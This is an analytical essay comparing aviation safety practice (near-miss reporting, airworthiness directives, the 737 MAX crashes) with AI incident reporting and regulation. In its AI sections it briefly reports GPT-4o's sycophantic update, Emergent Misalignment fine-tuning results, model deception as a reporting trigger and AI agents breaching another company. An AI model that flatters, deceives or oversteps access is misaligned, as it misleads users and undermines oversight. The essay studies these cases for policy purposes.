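| Radar data for helicopter Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 – February 2025 | 348 within 500 feet |

Michigan Public (2025) reported a total of 15,214 such encounters in 944,179 commercial operations, or one for every 62. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. (The number of pilots' reports was also 85, by coincidence.) Most of the 15,214 were probably not dangerous, because pilots near this airport often passed helicopters they could see. But anyone relying on the pilots' reports alone would have thought close calls happened once or twice a month.

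No single organization both saw the danger and dealt with it. The Army did not collect flight data from its helicopters or ask the FAA for any. Pilots in the brigade involved filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. The airline, PSA, studied its own pilots' reports but could not see the FAA's proximity data. Helicopter crews often never learned of a close call, because the collision warning sounded only in the airliner. When one operator learned that its helicopters had been setting off these warnings, it changed its procedures.

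The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs the control towers, had most of the data. Its automatic system produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. According to Homendy, the reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule and paid less attention to the risk. FAA rules also called for annual reviews of helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce records of any for Washington.

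After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet at almost the same spot in 2013, a group of controllers at the tower proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years but could not recall hearing why their superiors had not adopted it. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term only for places on the ground.

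Fear of punishment explains little of this. Some FAA staff feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would not talk to investigators until she had retired. But controllers at the tower told the NTSB they were comfortable using their confidential program, and they had filed 520 reports about the airport in under 13 years. ASRS solved the problem seen in 1974, when a warning did not get beyond one airline. In 2025 the warnings had reached the regulator, but the people who received them did not act.

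The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failures first in the probable cause. The agency placed the helicopter route so close to the runway approach, did not review its data, and did not act on recommendations. The report also lists the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet as a cause. The NTSB made 33 new recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and tell everyone involved in one while the data still exist.

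In September 2026 the NTSB judged the FAA's responses to 11 of the 33 recommendations "unacceptable", a label it uses when the FAA disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or takes too long. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that the main dispute was over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions other aircraft broadcast. Homendy said ADS-B In could have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The FAA's administrator had said in July that the agency could act on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. By then each house had passed its own bill, but neither had become law.

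The FAA closed the dangerous part of Route 4 within two months of the accident, and by September it had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities. It has been slower with changes that would impose costs on aircraft owners everywhere.

### Reporting rules for AI

An AI company today is in much the same position as United in 1974. It can discover a fault in its model, correct it and leave its competitors to find the same fault for themselves. The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI set up, contains more than 2,000 reports of harm that AI systems have done, but it does not track near misses.

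AI companies share some safety information privately. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement between companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how much they use the agreement.

Governments have begun to make reporting compulsory. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). In the European Union, the AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice specifies the reporting deadlines.

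| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | "Critical safety incidents", defined much as in California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights |
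| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Near misses | Mostly excluded, but deception counts even if it hurts nobody | As in California | No separate duty to report; the code treats them as background to a serious incident |

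Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor may find incidents that a company missed or preferred not to report.

Unlike ASRS, these laws make reporting compulsory, put the duty on companies rather than individuals, and send the reports to the government. Most importantly, they mainly require reports of harm that has already happened, so under a rule like California's, United would have had nothing to report in October 1974.

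In 2026, OpenAI's agents breached the company Hugging Face. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organization GovAI that September, notes that California officials did not think the breach met the threshold for a report. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

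Kara makes seven recommendations. Two would widen what companies must report, to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Three would help investigators: independent inquiries into serious cases, a list of the data that developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an action to the AI agent that took it. The sixth is for governments to try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. The last would require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, and somebody to check that they have done so and pass the lessons on to the industry.

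Experience at Reagan National suggests that the last of these matters most. Adding near misses would bring in many more reports, and a regulator without the staff or authority to act on them could end up like the Air Traffic Organization, with 874 reports and no near midair collisions. All of the proposals still need a regulator willing to use its powers.

Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but notes that experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident. Aviation has a measure, the distance between two aircraft, but the count near Washington was still either 15,214 or 85 depending on the distance chosen. AI has no obvious equivalent of distance. If a model tries to get around a restriction and fails, people may disagree about how close it came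 to doing harm, or whether it could have done any.

### Protecting reporters from liability

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues for "safe harbors", rules that would protect developers from legal liability arising from what they report. Without such protection, a company's lawyers may advise it to write down as little as possible. A legal duty to report only partly solves this, because often only the company knows an incident has occurred, and it can describe the incident accurately but unhelpfully. As a financial incentive, developers would also pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they took part in good faith.

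The case against shielding companies from lawsuits over incidents they report is that it would weaken liability, which gives companies a reason to prevent harm to other people by making them pay for it. If a company could escape a lawsuit by filing a report, carelessness would cost it less, and the people it had injured might get nothing. The company might even report everything it could think of, just for the protection.

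ASRS is a weaker precedent for safe harbors than it may appear. It waives only FAA penalties against individuals for honest mistakes, and it does not cover accidents. Pilots also have a strong reason to be careful regardless of the law, because they are on the aircraft. An AI company's managers do not share the danger, and they profit from releasing a product early. An engineer who notices that a model has done something alarming is a closer counterpart to a pilot. Protecting that engineer from dismissal would encourage reporting without excusing the company, and SB 53 already protects some employees as whistleblowers.

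A narrower safe harbor would stop regulators and injured people from using a report against the company that filed it, but would let them bring a case on other evidence, much as the FAA can still record a violation it learns about elsewhere. This answers much of the objection, but it would work less well for AI than for aviation. Radar tracks and control tower recordings exist whatever the pilot says, while an AI developer often holds nearly all the evidence. A narrow safe harbor would therefore be fair to victims only if the law also required developers to preserve their logs and hand them over when a court asked.

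## The Airbus A320 recall of 2025: one fix for a whole fleet

Thousands of recorded close encounters near Washington did not lead the FAA to move a helicopter route. In November 2025, however, regulators in Europe and the US responded to a single incident with no serious injuries by ordering work on thousands of airliners before they flew again. The regulators could act on one incident because the aircraft shared a design, and the airlines could comply quickly because most of the aircraft only needed older software reloaded.

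### The JetBlue incident

On October 30, 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 with 124 people on board, was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the autopilot corrected the path after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The altitude and injury figures come from the NTSB's preliminary account, as reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025).

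JetBlue first treated the event as a fault in one part. An A320 has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which help control its pitch and roll. The airline told the FAA that flight recorder data pointed to the second one, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. Its mechanics replaced the computer, tested the system and cleared the aircraft for service.

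Airbus looked for a cause that other aircraft might share. On November 28, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need. In an alert to airlines the same day, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), Airbus traced the vulnerability to one type of ELAC running software version L104. Earlier versions did not have it. Airbus had introduced L104 as part of an upgrade called "Safety Beyond Standard".

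The safety engineer Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes how radiation could do this. A high-energy particle hits a chip and flips a bit of data from 0 to 1 or the reverse. New software cannot stop the particles, but it can handle the corrupted data better or worse than the old version did. Designers often have three channels make the same calculation, so that two correct ones outvote a corrupted one. Programmers can also store several copies of a critical value and compare them, as Daniels did on the landing gear software of the Airbus A380. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not check, without enough protection of its own, but calls this a guess. In July 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) still described the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor".

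### Type certificates and airworthiness directives

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. The manufacturer earns it by showing that the design meets the safety rules, and it then covers every aircraft built to that design. Each aircraft also needs its own certificate of airworthiness, but the manufacturer doesn't repeat all the design tests for each one.

An airworthiness directive is a legally binding order to inspect, repair or modify every aircraft of a given design. Under the US rules in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues one when it finds that a product has an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. The rule sets no minimum number of accidents, so one event is enough if its cause lies in the design. Accidents caused by unrelated repair errors may not justify a directive, even if there are many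 of them.

Every copy of L104 was the same, so a flaw in one was in all of them, and replacing JetBlue's computer with another running L104 would not have solved the problem. Both ELACs on an affected aircraft could also have the flaw. This creates a risk of common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many units or safeguards fail together.

The FAA usually publishes a proposal before it issues a directive, as the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* explains, but it can skip this step in an emergency. EASA acts first on Airbus aircraft because it oversees their design. It issued an emergency directive on November 28, and the FAA issued its own the same day. According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which later replaced the emergency directive, in the worst case the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to remove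 L104 before the next flight after November 29. The only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

The evidence was thin, but the fix was cheap. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated three hours of labor per aircraft, or $255, and about $140,000 for the US fleet. This left out parts and canceled flights, but even a much larger bill would have been small compared with an airliner breaking up in the air. The regulators still took the same risk as the committee that returned the Comet to service in 1954, because if L104 did not cause the dive, the real cause remains on board.

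### Old software and new computers

Airbus said about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, roughly half the A320 family in service. The directives covered more aircraft because they also barred airlines from installing L104 on aircraft that did not yet have it in an affected configuration. In the US, for example, the FAA counted 2,007 aircraft under its order, but only about 550 of them might need work.

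On most affected aircraft, a mechanic could connect a data loader in the cockpit and upload the previous software version, L103+. Airbus allowed three hours for this. Some aircraft or computers could not accept software that way, so mechanics had to remove both ELACs and fit others that already held the older version. CTV News carried an early estimate that more than 1,000 aircraft might need new hardware. Within days the number had fallen below that, according to Aaj News' *Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall* (2025). Both figures came from unnamed industry sources rather than from Airbus or EASA.

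On December 1, Airbus (2025) said that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the modification. Over the weekend, airlines had had to work out which of their aircraft the alert covered, because it gave no serial numbers and Airbus had no up-to-date list of which aircraft ran which software. At least one large airline had too few data loaders. The Colombian airline Avianca stopped taking bookings for travel before December 8. Industry executives thought the criticism of Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes was part of the reason Airbus moved fast and apologized publicly.

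EASA's July 2026 directive now lets airlines use later ELACs that Airbus approves as well as L103+, but still not L104.

### UPS Flight 2976 and the letter from Boeing

On November 4, 2025, five days after the JetBlue incident, UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11 cargo jet, was taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, when its left engine and the pylon attaching it to the wing tore away. The crash killed three crew members and 12 people on the ground, according to Homendy (2026) in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*.

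The FAA grounded the MD-11 four days later, before anyone had established the cause. On November 14 it extended the order to the older DC-10 and the MD-10 because their engine mounts were similar. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) covered 167 US aircraft. As with the A320, one event justified an order for the whole design, but the MD-11's fault had been appearing in service for 23 years.

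The failure began in a steel bearing that joins the pylon to the wing. Fatigue cracks started in a grease groove on the inside of the bearing's outer ring, called the race. A broken race could damage the two metal lugs that held the bearing. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports that an operator told Boeing in 2002 about a broken race and a bent lug. In 2007 mechanics found a broken race and a cracked lug on another operator's MD-11. Boeing's safety review board decided that this was "not a safety issue". According to the company's analysis, a crack in a lug would hardly grow, and if one lug failed the other would hold, but both broke at Louisville.

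Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and recommended the new part in a 2008 service letter. Manufacturers usually send service letters for routine information and service bulletins for more serious safety problems. Boeing did not mention the cracked lug. It updated the letter in 2011 to report four failures on three aircraft, but said they would not create a "safety of flight condition", according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*. Airlines could still fit the old type of bearing as a replacement. Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the MD-11's original maker, McDonnell Douglas, had used the same phrase about failures of this kind of bearing race in a 1980 bulletin.

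UPS read both letters and did not change its maintenance program. Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* (2026) describes filings in which UPS said it had relied on Boeing's judgment, while Boeing said that airlines are responsible for maintaining their own aircraft. After the crash, UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s and found broken races on three.

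A directive would have taken the decision away from UPS, but the FAA would first have had to find an unsafe condition, and it lacked the facts to do so. The NTSB found ten other failures of this bearing. Operators had reported seven of them to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two of them to both. Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year, of which 50 to 100 lead to directives, so the FAA can easily overlook a case that the company has marked as harmless. In 2014 the FAA let Boeing postpone the first advanced inspection of the lugs from 19,900 flights to 29,260, although the aircraft with the cracked lug in 2007 had made only 6,058 flights.

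Airbus's alert about the A320 was also only a manufacturer's notice until EASA made it legally binding. The two manufacturers differed mainly in how they judged the danger. Airbus assumed the worst after one event, while Boeing continued to trust its analysis after several.

In May 2026 the FAA allowed MD-11s to fly again with new bearings and more frequent inspections. The latest bearing has a life limit of 4,000 flights. The NTSB (2026) said at the close of its hearing on the crash that it hoped to finish its report by May 2027.

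### Why Downer trusts service more than tests

John Downer's book *Rational Accidents* (2024) offers one explanation of how competent engineers can be so wrong about a lug. Downer had already argued that nobody can test an airliner for long enough to prove the reliability that regulators want, and the book adds that calculation cannot fill the gap. Engineers who calculate that two parts will not fail together have to assume something about how the parts affect each other, and those who test a part have to assume that the laboratory resembles the world in every way that matters. Further tests can check some of these assumptions, but those tests need assumptions too. A few will be false even though it was reasonable to believe them. Downer calls the accidents that result "rational accidents" because they can happen without anyone being careless.

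One of Downer's main examples is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof over Hawaii in April 1988. A flight attendant was swept out and died. Boeing had designed the fuselage so that any tear would stop at reinforcing strips and let the air out safely. It had also put a section of fuselage through 150,000 pressure cycles, far more than the nearly 90,000 flights this aircraft had made. But the aircraft had also spent 19 years in warm, salty air, which the test section had not. The glue between its panels had failed, and many small cracks had formed along a row of rivets. The cracks joined into a tear that ran past the strips.

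Downer therefore attributes the safety of airliners to long service, in which investigators find the false assumptions in a design and manufacturers carry the corrected design over to the next model. The corrections would be of little use if designs changed greatly between models.

The A320 recall fits Downer's account well. The type had been in service since 1988, and the suspected fault came from a recent change to one of its computers, so the remedy was to undo that change. The MD-11 fits less easily. Its design was stable and its long service exposed the fault, but that helped nobody until someone put the reports together correctly. A stable design also keeps any fault that people have failed to recognize.

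Downer argues that nuclear reactors need comparable reliability but cannot achieve it in the same way. There are far fewer reactors than aircraft, they vary more, and a public that accepts occasional air crashes will not accept a series of meltdowns in order to learn from them. About 440 reactors running all year would accumulate fewer than four million hours, while the 38 million scheduled flights of 2025 add up to about 76 million hours if the average flight lasts two hours. Nuclear regulators therefore have to rely on advance calculations, which Downer thinks cannot support so much confidence.

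### New aircraft that were safe from the start

Manufacturers have nevertheless introduced substantially new airliners without a series of crashes. The Boeing 777, the company's first fly-by-wire airliner, entered service in 1995, and no passenger died in a 777 crash until 2013. The Boeing 787, whose fuselage and wings are made largely of carbon-fiber composite, began carrying passengers in 2011 and had its first fatal crash in June 2025. These records suggest that reliability does not come only from long service with nearly identical aircraft.

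Downer's answer, that earlier military use makes such aircraft less new than they look, is partly right. But if every safe new aircraft counts as similar enough to the old ones, no aircraft could prove the theory wrong. The parts that really were new are more informative. One was the 787's large lithium-ion battery, which Boeing had estimated would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight-hours. In January 2013 two failed within ten days, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. Regulators grounded the 787 until Boeing had put the batteries in steel enclosures vented to the outside.

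The A320 had three fatal crashes in its first four years, and in at least two of them the pilots appear to have misunderstood what the new automation was doing. So Downer has good evidence that engineers' predictions about new equipment can be badly wrong. But nobody died because of the 787's batteries. A wrong prediction need not cause a disaster if other safeguards work and someone acts on the first warnings.

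A similar reply applies to reactors. Operators can learn from failed pumps and valves long before a core melts, and because France built most of its reactors in a few standardized series, experience with one is more relevant to the next. Downer also shows only that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate in advance, so a reactor may still be that reliable. The argument is strongest against treating a very small calculated probability as a fact.

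### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI carried out something like the A320 recall on a single product in April 2025. On April 24 and 25, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledges that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

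The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of early users liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, it could see from public use that something was wrong. To reduce the problem, it changed the system prompt that night, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

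The rollback was faster than the A320 recall, and users did not have to do anything. It restored the earlier behavior for everyone, although it could not undo advice people had already acted on. It also did not isolate a single cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked helpful but had done harm in combination. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together the changes had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

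Restoring an old model is much more predictable than correcting a new one. Airbus could replace the software in one computer and leave the rest of the aircraft alone. A language model has no separate flattery component to replace, because the same learned numbers, called weights, contribute to many kinds of behavior. Developers usually have to train the model further, which can change behavior they did not intend to change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time on a selected set, while the original model gave almost none. The researchers chose harmful training data, so an ordinary update should do much less damage, but their result is a reason not to assume that a narrow correction will have only narrow effects.

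Models also change too quickly for long service to be strong evidence that they are safe. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year and replaced it as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, 15 months after its release. The MD-11 had flown with its bearing for about 12 years before Boeing received the first report of a broken one. Most AI models would be retired before a fault that slow appeared, and developers could unknowingly pass it on to the next model.

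One advantage of AI here is how many people use it. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so people could discover a common fault in a weekend. Developers can probably learn about frequent, visible faults faster than aircraft makers do. This is less likely for faults that are rare or that users do not notice or mind. Many users enjoyed ChatGPT's flattery, at least at first.

No regulator ordered OpenAI to withdraw the update. GPT-4o had no equivalent of a type certificate. Other developers also train on people's ratings, but nobody was required to check whether their models had the same fault. A directive for AI would be harder to write than one for the A320. EASA could list the part numbers of the affected computers, whereas two companies' models might share a training method and a tendency to flatter without sharing any component.

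### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because the model ran on computers OpenAI controlled. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run, copy and alter the model without the developer's help. In April 2024 a Microsoft team released the weights of a model called WizardLM-2 but soon withdrew them because the team had missed a required test for toxic output. The technology site 404 Media reported that people had already downloaded the weights and posted them elsewhere.

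The FAA could send its A320 order to all known US owners and operators, because aircraft are registered and hard to hide. Airbus did not know which software each aircraft was running, but the airlines could look it up and had good reason to. Nobody has a list of who holds a copy of a published AI model. Websites can take down the original and the developer can release a corrected version, but anyone who has a copy and prefers the faulty version can keep using it. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to find any serious fault before release, using the kind of advance testing that Downer considers least able to prove a technology safe.

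## The Boeing 737 MAX: what fatal crashes cost companies

Nine days after a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA sent airlines an emergency airworthiness directive with instructions for pilots on how to respond to the fault. The fault remained in the aircraft, and four months later a second MAX crashed in much the same way. The crashes killed 346 people on board and cost Boeing tens of billions of dollars. Economists have studied such losses for decades, because some argue that fear of them makes companies careful even without a strict regulator.

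### Software that relied on one sensor

The MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled with the nose high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, so that the MAX would feel like older 737s and airlines could avoid expensive retraining. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

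MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, passed a threshold. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, begins its account with a near miss.

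On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air mechanic in Denpasar fitted a refurbished sensor to a MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor's false readings triggered MCAS, and the two pilots struggled to keep the nose up. A third pilot traveling in the cockpit told them to switch off the power to the stabilizer, which saved the flight. After landing, the captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabilizer or the switches. The next morning, the aircraft took off with another crew as Flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A diver also died during the recovery.

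Hardly any MAX pilots had heard of MCAS. Boeing had asked the FAA to leave it out of the flight crew manual, and the FAA had agreed. The directive of November 7 did not name it either, because an FAA manager had removed the only mention from the draft. The FAA's administrator later said an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency, when they only needed to follow the known procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that an MCAS failure produced different signs from an ordinary runaway, which made it slower to diagnose. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive, after many had asked.

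Boeing also had evidence that pilots might respond too slowly. FAA guidance allowed four seconds to recognize and react to a runaway stabilizer. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA.

### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

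On December 3, 2018, the FAA estimated that if Boeing never corrected MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes during its life, killing over 2,900 people, even with the directive in force. The committee describes this as one crash every two years and accuses the FAA of gambling with the public's safety.

That rate applied to a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years. Spread evenly, 15 crashes would be one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, and the few hundred MAXs in use would complete only about 200 aircraft-years by then, so the estimate implied roughly a 2% chance of another crash before the fix. This makes the decision to keep the MAX flying easier to understand, though 2% is still very high for an airliner.

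The FAA's larger mistake was assuming that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. Of the two Lion Air crews that had already faced the failure, one had crashed and the other had needed a third pilot. Two cases cannot establish a rate, but if half of all crews failed to respond correctly, the same calculation would predict about one crash by July.

The FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee that the MAX could keep flying because its design relied on pilots to intervene. In February 2019, he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Boeing had told American Airlines' pilots in November 2018 that the new software might take six weeks. The company delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

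On March 10, 2019, an angle-of-attack sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 just after it left Addis Ababa. The pilots cut the power to the stabilizer, as the directive instructed, but could not move it far enough by hand and later restored the power. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

European regulators banned the MAX before the FAA did. The FAA grounded it on March 13 and let it return 20 months later, on November 18, 2020. The corrected software compares both sensors and can no longer push the nose down repeatedly, and pilots must now train in a simulator. The FAA defended its response, telling Fox Business that it had acted within about a week of the Lion Air crash (*Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*). An expert panel of the National Academies later made 13 recommendations for improving how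 the FAA assesses risk. The agency declined to discuss the 2018 assessment with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

### Boeing's losses

Boeing's shares fell 11% in the two trading days after the Ethiopian crash, cutting its market value by almost $27 billion (Fortune, 2019). Investors had not expected the earlier Lion Air crash to do Boeing lasting harm, and the shares had closed at a record high on March 1, four months after that crash and nine days before the Ethiopian one.

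In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it about $18.6 billion. About $8.3 billion of this was compensation for airlines, and most of the rest came from slower and interrupted production. Boeing's net orders for 2019 were minus 87, after subtracting cancellations and orders it no longer expected to fill. Customers canceled more than 600 MAXs in 2020, but the pandemic makes it impossible to say how many of those cancellations were due to the crashes.

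In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a federal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA about MCAS. Of that, airlines received $1.77 billion, which Boeing had already included in its earlier estimates, and the victims' families received $500 million. The fine was $243.6 million, less than 2% of what Boeing expected the grounding to cost. Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, but a judge dismissed the case in November 2025 under a new agreement worth about $1.1 billion. Boeing also settled most of the families' own lawsuits.

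### Lost market value and lost passengers

Most crashes cost companies far less than the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing. Economists usually measure the loss with an event study, which compares a company's share price after a crash with the price expected from the movement of the whole market. The difference shows how much investors think the crash will cost the company, including fines, lawsuits and lost sales. Other studies count passengers.

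In 1987, Don Chance and Stephen Ferris published an early event study of almost 50 US crashes, which Havelaar summarizes in a bachelor's thesis. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) examined both share prices and departures from expected demand in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*. Andrew Chalk studied manufacturers in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (1987), which covers fatal crashes that raised doubts about an aircraft's structure. Walker and colleagues (2005) studied airlines and manufacturers together, and Wong and Yeh (2003) studied passengers in Taiwan.

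| Study | Crashes | Loss of market value | Loss of passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance and Ferris | Almost 50 in the US | 1.2% on the day, nothing significant afterwards | – |
| Borenstein and Zimmerman | US, 1960–1985 | $4.5 million on average | 10–15% of one month's traffic |
| Walker and colleagues | 138 involving US airlines, 1962–2003 | 2.8% for airlines, 0.8% for manufacturers | – |
| Chalk | Fatal crashes with structural doubts | $21.3 million for the manufacturer | – |
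| Wong and Yeh | Taiwan, 1981–1999 | – | 22% a month for about two and a half months |

In *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, Moses and Savage estimate that an average US jet airline lost about $40 million in revenue from passengers who stayed away after a crash, almost nine times the fall in its market value. Only part of the lost revenue is lost profit, and investors may have expected the passengers to return. The evidence that passengers stayed away was also weak. Borenstein and Zimmerman found little or no effect on demand before the US deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterward.

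Other airlines can gain or lose from a crash. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998), which used US data from 1978 to 1996, found that other airlines' share prices did better the more their routes overlapped with those of the airline that had crashed. This suggests that some passengers switched to direct rivals. But the paper also found a loss that did not depend on overlap, perhaps because some people became less willing to fly with any airline. In Taiwan, demand for the other airlines fell temporarily by 5%.

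### Penalties depend on blame

A crash should cost a company future sales only if customers think the company is more likely to have another. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney tested this in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989) by comparing crashes that were the airline's fault with crashes that were not. Share prices fell significantly only when the airline was at fault. Higher insurance premiums explained less than half of that fall, and the rest probably came from damage to the airline's reputation.

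*Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) reviews work by Krieger and Chen, who found that aircraft manufacturers' shares fell by almost 0.5% just after an accident. The shares kept falling for weeks if the manufacturer might be at fault, but recovered if it was not.

This may explain why investors reacted so differently to the two MAX crashes. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union banned it from 2007 to 2016, so people could easily suspect its mechanics and pilots. Ethiopian Airlines had a much better reputation, and after two similar crashes at unrelated airlines, the obvious explanation was a problem with the aircraft.

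Cró and colleagues then studied eight nonfatal events in the first half of 2024, including the loss of a door panel from an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Boeing's shares fell and those of its rivals Airbus and Embraer rose. The 55 airlines in the study showed no significant change overall, but those that relied heavily on Boeing aircraft lost value. Investors seem to have blamed the manufacturer, although three of the events fell within five days of each other in March, which makes their effects hard to separate.

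### Do markets enforce safety?

In a simple model by Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, an airline's expected safety cost per flight is

e(S) + (1 − S) × D

where S is the probability that the flight does not crash, e(S) is what the airline spends on prevention, and D is what a crash would cost the airline. Each further improvement in safety costs more than the last. The airline's costs are lowest when one more unit of safety costs exactly as much as it saves in expected crash losses, or e′(S) = D. If D is smaller than the harm a crash does to everyone, the cheapest level of safety for the airline is lower than the best level for society. Airlines will do more only if passengers notice the extra safety and pay for it.

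In practice, a crash often costs a company too little to give it enough incentive to prevent one. Borenstein and Zimmerman note that insurance covers most of an airline's direct costs, leaving the loss of demand as the main uninsured penalty. The fall in market value they measured was tiny compared with the total cost of a crash to society. Insurers can restore some of the incentive by charging careless airlines more, but only if they can recognize carelessness before a crash.

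Delay also matters, because an airline saves money on training and maintenance immediately, while, as Savage points out, even a very careless airline may go several years without a visible increase in crashes. A company near bankruptcy may expect to be out of business before it faces the consequences. Nancy Rose examined 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that a one-standard-deviation fall in profitability was associated with a 7.5% higher accident rate. The link appeared only among small and medium-sized airlines. Accidents also reduce profits, so it is uncertain which causes which, but a heavy penalty could leave an airline with less to spend on preventing the next crash.

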